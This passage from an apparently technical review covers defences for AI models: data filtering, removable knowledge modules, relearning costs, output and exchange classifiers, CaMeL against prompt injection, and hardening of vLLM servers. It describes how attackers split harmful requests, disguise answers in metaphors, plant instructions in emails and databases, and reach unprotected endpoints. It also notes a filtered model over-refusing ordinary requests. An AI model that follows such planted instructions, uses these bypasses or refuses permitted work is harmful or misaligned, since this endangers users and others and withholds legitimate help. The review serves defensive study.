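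They measured the effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation spent with token filtering and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods had a smaller effect on smaller models.

A model may still be able to recognize questions it should refuse after their subject has been filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model did badly at this and refused many ordinary requests too.

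Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that process amino acid sequences instead of words. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins, and this gap generally widened with model size. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, so the average overstates the protection for other families.

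Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, their program took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

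| Training | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made relearning take about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone, up from three times in a model with 113 million parameters. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Suppression had little effect on the model's performance on general text but made it somewhat worse at biology.

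### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter depends on accurate labels, and a few missed documents may be enough to teach a model something dangerous. A developer can instead let the model train on the dangerous text but store what it learns from that text in a part that can be deleted.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some neurons and attention heads in every layer. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. For articles labelled as something else, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. Articles with uncertain labels could update the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

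Mislabelled text does less damage with this method than with filtering. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that part too, so what the model learns from it is removed with the rest. However, the model needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Shilov and colleagues also compared how fast different models relearned biology, which helps show whether the knowledge was missing or only suppressed. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens to match an ordinary model. Models that had never trained on articles labelled as biology needed 85 million with a looser filter and 92 million with a stricter one. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the unlearned model should have needed about as many tokens as the filtered ones. The model with the deleted part needed 92 million.

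Rathi and Radford found a similar gap between RMU, an unlearning method, and filtering individual tokens out of the training data. Teaching the model the missing knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU. After filtering whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as much, so a coarse filter may protect little better than unlearning.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own small module. If $h$ is the input to a layer's processing step, $E_1$ the shared core and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ the modules, the output is

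$$E_1(h)+\sum_{i=2}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where each $m_i$ is 1 if the host switches the module on and 0 if not. In their main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Four modules allow $2^4=16$ combinations from a single training run, so a company could give a vetted virologist the virology module and withhold it from everyone else. Before publishing the weights, it would have to delete the module, because a downloader could simply switch it back on.

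With modules removed, models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters performed much like models trained on filtered data. In both cases, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as the models grew. When half the labels were missing, removing modules limited knowledge of those subjects more than filtering did. Performance on them matched that of an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. That is still a good deal of ability, although much of it may be general skill with language.

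Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the removed ability. They have not tested the method on models as large as the leading ones or checked whether later chat training weakens the separation.

### The price of relearning

The methods in these experiments all slow relearning, but none prevents it. Even ten thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle, because O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50, and that an attacker could reverse the filter's effect for less than $100. In their own experiments, restoring the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end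 chip and cost $47 to $79.

These prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the larger obstacle for language models, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. A collection of truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble, and whoever assembled it would already have much of the information the filter was meant to withhold. Nobody has measured how good the data would need to be, so a cheaper and less accurate collection might be enough.

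It is also unclear how the computation needed to recover removed knowledge will change with model size. Larger protein models needed more computation, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. The difference in training data may partly explain the disagreement, since every protein model was trained on the same amount of text, while larger language models were trained on more.

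### Inference, documents and search tools

A model can also do fairly well on a subject missing from its training data by applying what it learned from other data. Maiwald and colleagues tested their smallest and largest models, with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. When viral proteins were filtered out of the training data, the largest model's improvement over the smallest was 36% as large as when they were included. On other proteins, it was 99% as large. The 36% must have come mostly from proteins that the filter left in, including some that closely resemble viral ones.

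A developer could also remove related subjects, but the model would lose useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when the two overlap heavily. The experiments also provide little evidence about how far a much stronger model could get by reasoning from ordinary textbooks, because the models tested were too small to reason well.

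An attacker who has a relevant document can put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the right paper's abstract. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made the models fail even with the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, none of the defences worked.

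Someone who can find the document could also read it without a model, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in such cases. This argument is most convincing when the document states the answer plainly. A model could help more by explaining a technical paper to a novice or combining details from several sources, but the study's questions did not test either use.

Agents can find the documents themselves. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) gave unlearned models tools such as web search and document retrieval, and they then scored nearly as well on the forgotten material as the original models did with the same tools. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) also tested agents with a memory that persists between tasks. The memory helped them keep the abilities they were supposed to keep, but it also restored access to forgotten material, to a degree that varied between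 models.

On a hosted service, the company can choose which sources its model may search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when it is serving trusted users. With a downloaded model, the user chooses the search tool and the library.

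## Protections enforced outside the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections that users cannot remove. A classifier can check each answer before the user receives it, a separate program can decide which actions an agent may take, and the server can reject inputs in unexpected formats. Answer checks and action permissions apply to the model's output, so in principle they work whether a request arrived as text, odd tokens, an image or a soft prompt. Format checks instead ensure that input from any user of the server reaches the model only in the form its safeguards assume.

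### Classifiers at both ends

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained two classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow, such as explanations of school chemistry, and what to block, such as help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers to fit the rules. The researchers then had programs translate, reword and disguise these examples, and fine-tuned two language models on the results.

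The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learned to block requests for a reply in code, because such a reply can look harmless to anyone who has not seen the request. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the server cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. If $s_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens and $\tau$ the threshold, an answer of $T$ tokens gets through in full only when

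$$\max_{t\le T} s_t\le\tau.$$

A single high estimate from the classifier is enough to stop an answer, so a longer answer gives it more chances both to catch harm and to raise a false alarm.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 3,200 to 7,400 hours on it. They had to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the most successful participant got six answers across all their reports.

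Sharma and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets six answers out of ten would still be far from finishing a long project. If a project has ten independent steps that each need a detailed answer, and the chance of getting each answer is 60%, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They present this kind of calculation only as an illustration, since real steps are not independent and an attacker may find some answers elsewhere.

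Some of the partial successes were less useful than their scores suggest. A language model graded the answers by awarding points for expected details, and many participants earned points by getting very long answers or by rewording a question until it sounded harmless. One report seemed to be a complete success, but it resulted from a bug in the server software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

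The prototype was far too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the competition's participants never attacked this version, so the evidence of resistance to human attackers and the evidence of low refusal rates and modest added computation come from different systems. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the broader rules that the participants had faced.

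### Answers to requests that were not text

The output classifier never reads the request, so it should be able to recognize weapon instructions even if a soft prompt or an optimized picture produced them. Sharma and colleagues did not measure this. Some participants put text in pictures, but the paper gives no separate success rate for those attempts.

It is also unclear how well the output classifier would work without the input classifier. On a sample of prompts from the competition, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier therefore stopped most of the attacks that got past refusal training. But it could not read a request hidden in a soft prompt, so the output classifier would have to stop many attacks that the input classifier stopped in this test.

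*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the earlier system. Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless material. They got past the output classifier by having the model replace chemical names with harmless words or answer in metaphors. Such disguises can make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

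Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The final system saves computation by starting with a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the chat model's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the server combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. The extra computation it needed was 3.5% of what the previous generation needed.

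People made 198,000 attempts to break the new system over about 1,736 hours. They found one method that got it to answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail, and none that got it to answer all eight. People had found 13 such methods against the previous generation in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four, so finding only one may be partly luck. Experts working outside the reward programme had also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

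Checking the request along with the answer makes it harder to disguise a harmful answer, but the protection then depends partly on how the input arrives. If the attacker uses a soft prompt, a classifier that reads only text cannot use that prompt to interpret a coded answer. The probe may do better because it reads activations, but Cunningham and colleagues report no tests of it against soft prompts or optimized pictures. Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination, as described in the impossibility arguments about filters. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect this when the answers come from separate conversations.

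### Permissions on actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything a content classifier would flag, since a payment to a thief looks like any other payment. The user may be honest, and the attack may come from a prompt injection in an email or web page the agent reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a defense that restricts which data may influence which actions.

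Suppose a user writes, "Pay the plumber the amount in her latest email," and has the plumber's account number saved in a contact list. From the descriptions of CaMeL by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the system would handle this in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount, looks up the account and sends the money.
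2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot send money itself.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the email keeps the email's label.
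5. Before sending the money, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool, and allows or refuses the payment.

Now suppose the email also tells the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The plan has no such step, and the email cannot add one because the planning model never reads it. If $u$ is the user's request, $P(u)$ the set of action sequences that the plan allows, and $A(u,e)$ what the agent does when the email is $e$, then

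$$A(u,e)\in P(u)\quad\text{for every } e.$$

This property, called control-flow integrity, does not require any model to recognize an attack, so it holds regardless of the email's wording or pictures.

The email can still change the values that the plan uses. A false invoice might make the quarantined model return $5,000 instead of $50, and only the policy can stop the plan from paying it. *CaMeLoT* gives an example of a strict rule:

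$$\text{money is sent}\;\Rightarrow\;\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\lor\text{amount tainted}),$$

where "tainted" means computed from untrusted data. Under this rule, the interpreter would refuse to pay the false invoice, but it would refuse the honest one too, because both amounts came from an email. The user would have to type in the amount. A looser rule that covered only the recipient would let the honest payment through, along with the false amount. It would still stop an email from changing the recipient's address, an attack that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses to illustrate CaMeL's policies.

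### What the permissions cost

The original version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, according to Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, later tested it on cheaper models from four companies. Their attack program had six rounds to improve each injection, using only the knowledge of whether earlier versions had worked. These are the combined results for banking, messaging and travel tasks:

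| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested. The few attacks that succeeded against it were all on travel tasks, and none succeeded on banking tasks. But CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. This is a poor trade-off for a model that already resists most injections. Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate fell by 30 percentage points with CaMeL, although attacks had succeeded only 1.8% of the time without it.

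Part of this loss comes from CaMeL's design. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know which actions to take, but CaMeL's planning model is not allowed to read it. Such requests are also the most dangerous to allow. Without a defence, a standard injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini on 87.5% of requests where the choice of action depended on outside content, compared with 43.3% of requests that specified everything.

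### Agents that read the screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so the right action depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this case. The planning model writes a program with branches for likely situations, such as a cookie notice that must be closed. A quarantined vision model then examines the screen, and its output determines which branch the program takes and where it clicks. Even an attacker who optimizes every pixel of an image cannot add an action to the plan.

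A picture can still steer the agent into the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels also misled the vision model, even when a second model checked its answers. Policies are harder to write for these agents because a click at a certain position has no fixed meaning, unlike an action such as "send money".

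With five attempts at each task, at least one of which had to succeed, the design kept 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a single attempt, it kept 28%. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Most of the tests measured performance on ordinary computer tasks. Performance depended mainly on the planning model, so better planners may reduce the loss.

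### Trusted requests and correct labels

CaMeL assumes that the user's own request is safe. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, warn that attackers can trick a user into pasting malicious instructions into a request, and the planning model would then follow them. CaMeL also does not stop a user who wants to do harm, unless a policy forbids the action. A summary may also repeat a planted instruction to the user, who might carry it out by hand.

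A program can also leak information while obeying every rule about who may read it. If it visits a web page a secret number of times, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops. They also expect large organisations to struggle to keep hundreds of tool policies consistent. Asking the user to approve every doubtful action would be simpler, but people who see too many warnings start to approve them without reading. Tallam and Miller would therefore ask only about actions that change something, and apply the strictest checks to those that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

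Labels can get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The agent that searched the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted user request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any system in which agents call other agents this way has the same weakness if it uses an untrusted data source.

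This is an example of the trust inheritance that Schwarz described, and the repair resembles Schwarz's recommendation to record where content came from. With the repair, agents send each other instructions and data separately, and the data keeps its labels. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. Standard attacks therefore seem to hit the flaw rarely, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

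### Enforcing the interface

A host can also ensure that requests arrive only in the form its safeguards expect. To confine users to $X_1$, a server has to reject token IDs and embeddings, remove reserved markers from the text, and apply the chat template and tokenizer itself. The interface assumption then depends on the host's own systems, which engineers can test and repair. They also have to secure every route to the model, because the assumption is false if even one overlooked route accepts other forms of input.

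vLLM's *Security*, a guide for people who run that serving program, shows how easily such an entrance can stay open. An operator can require callers to present a secret key, but the key protects only some of the server's endpoints, the addresses that accept requests. One unprotected endpoint offers the same access to the model as the protected ones, and another can update the model's weights. Anyone who reached that one could go from $X_1$ to $X_5$ without having to defeat a single filter. The guide recommends putting a separate program, called a reverse proxy, in front of the server. The proxy passes on only requests to approved endpoints and can add its own authentication, limits and logs.

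Turning off prompt embeddings may not be enough, because vLLM also has input formats for image, audio and video embeddings. A user who can send image embeddings can send vectors that the image encoder would not produce from a real picture. vLLM's default limit of 2 GiB on each such input protects only the server's memory.

vLLM also lets a single request ask for up to 16,384 answers by default, and the guide suggests 64 or 128 for public servers to save computing resources. That still gives an attacker many attempts, so a host that worries about harmful answers also needs limits across requests. To apply them it has to know who is calling, and an attacker with several accounts can still get more attempts than intended.

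Hosts often protect internal endpoints by making them reachable only from their own network. This fails if the model can run code inside that network. One of vLLM's optional demonstration tools runs model-written code in a container that, by default, may be able to reach other internal machines. An attacker could then use prompt injection to make the model contact an endpoint that the attacker cannot reach from outside.

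All of these measures depend on keeping the weights private, so the host also has to protect the weight files, the machines that load them and the staff accounts with access to either. The host cannot undo a theft of the weights the way it can replace a stolen key.

None of these protections comes with a downloaded model, because the classifiers, the interpreter and the proxy are separate programs. An honest user of a downloaded agent has good reason to install CaMeL, because it protects them from malicious instructions in emails and web pages. An output classifier mainly protects other people, and a user who wants harmful answers will not install one.
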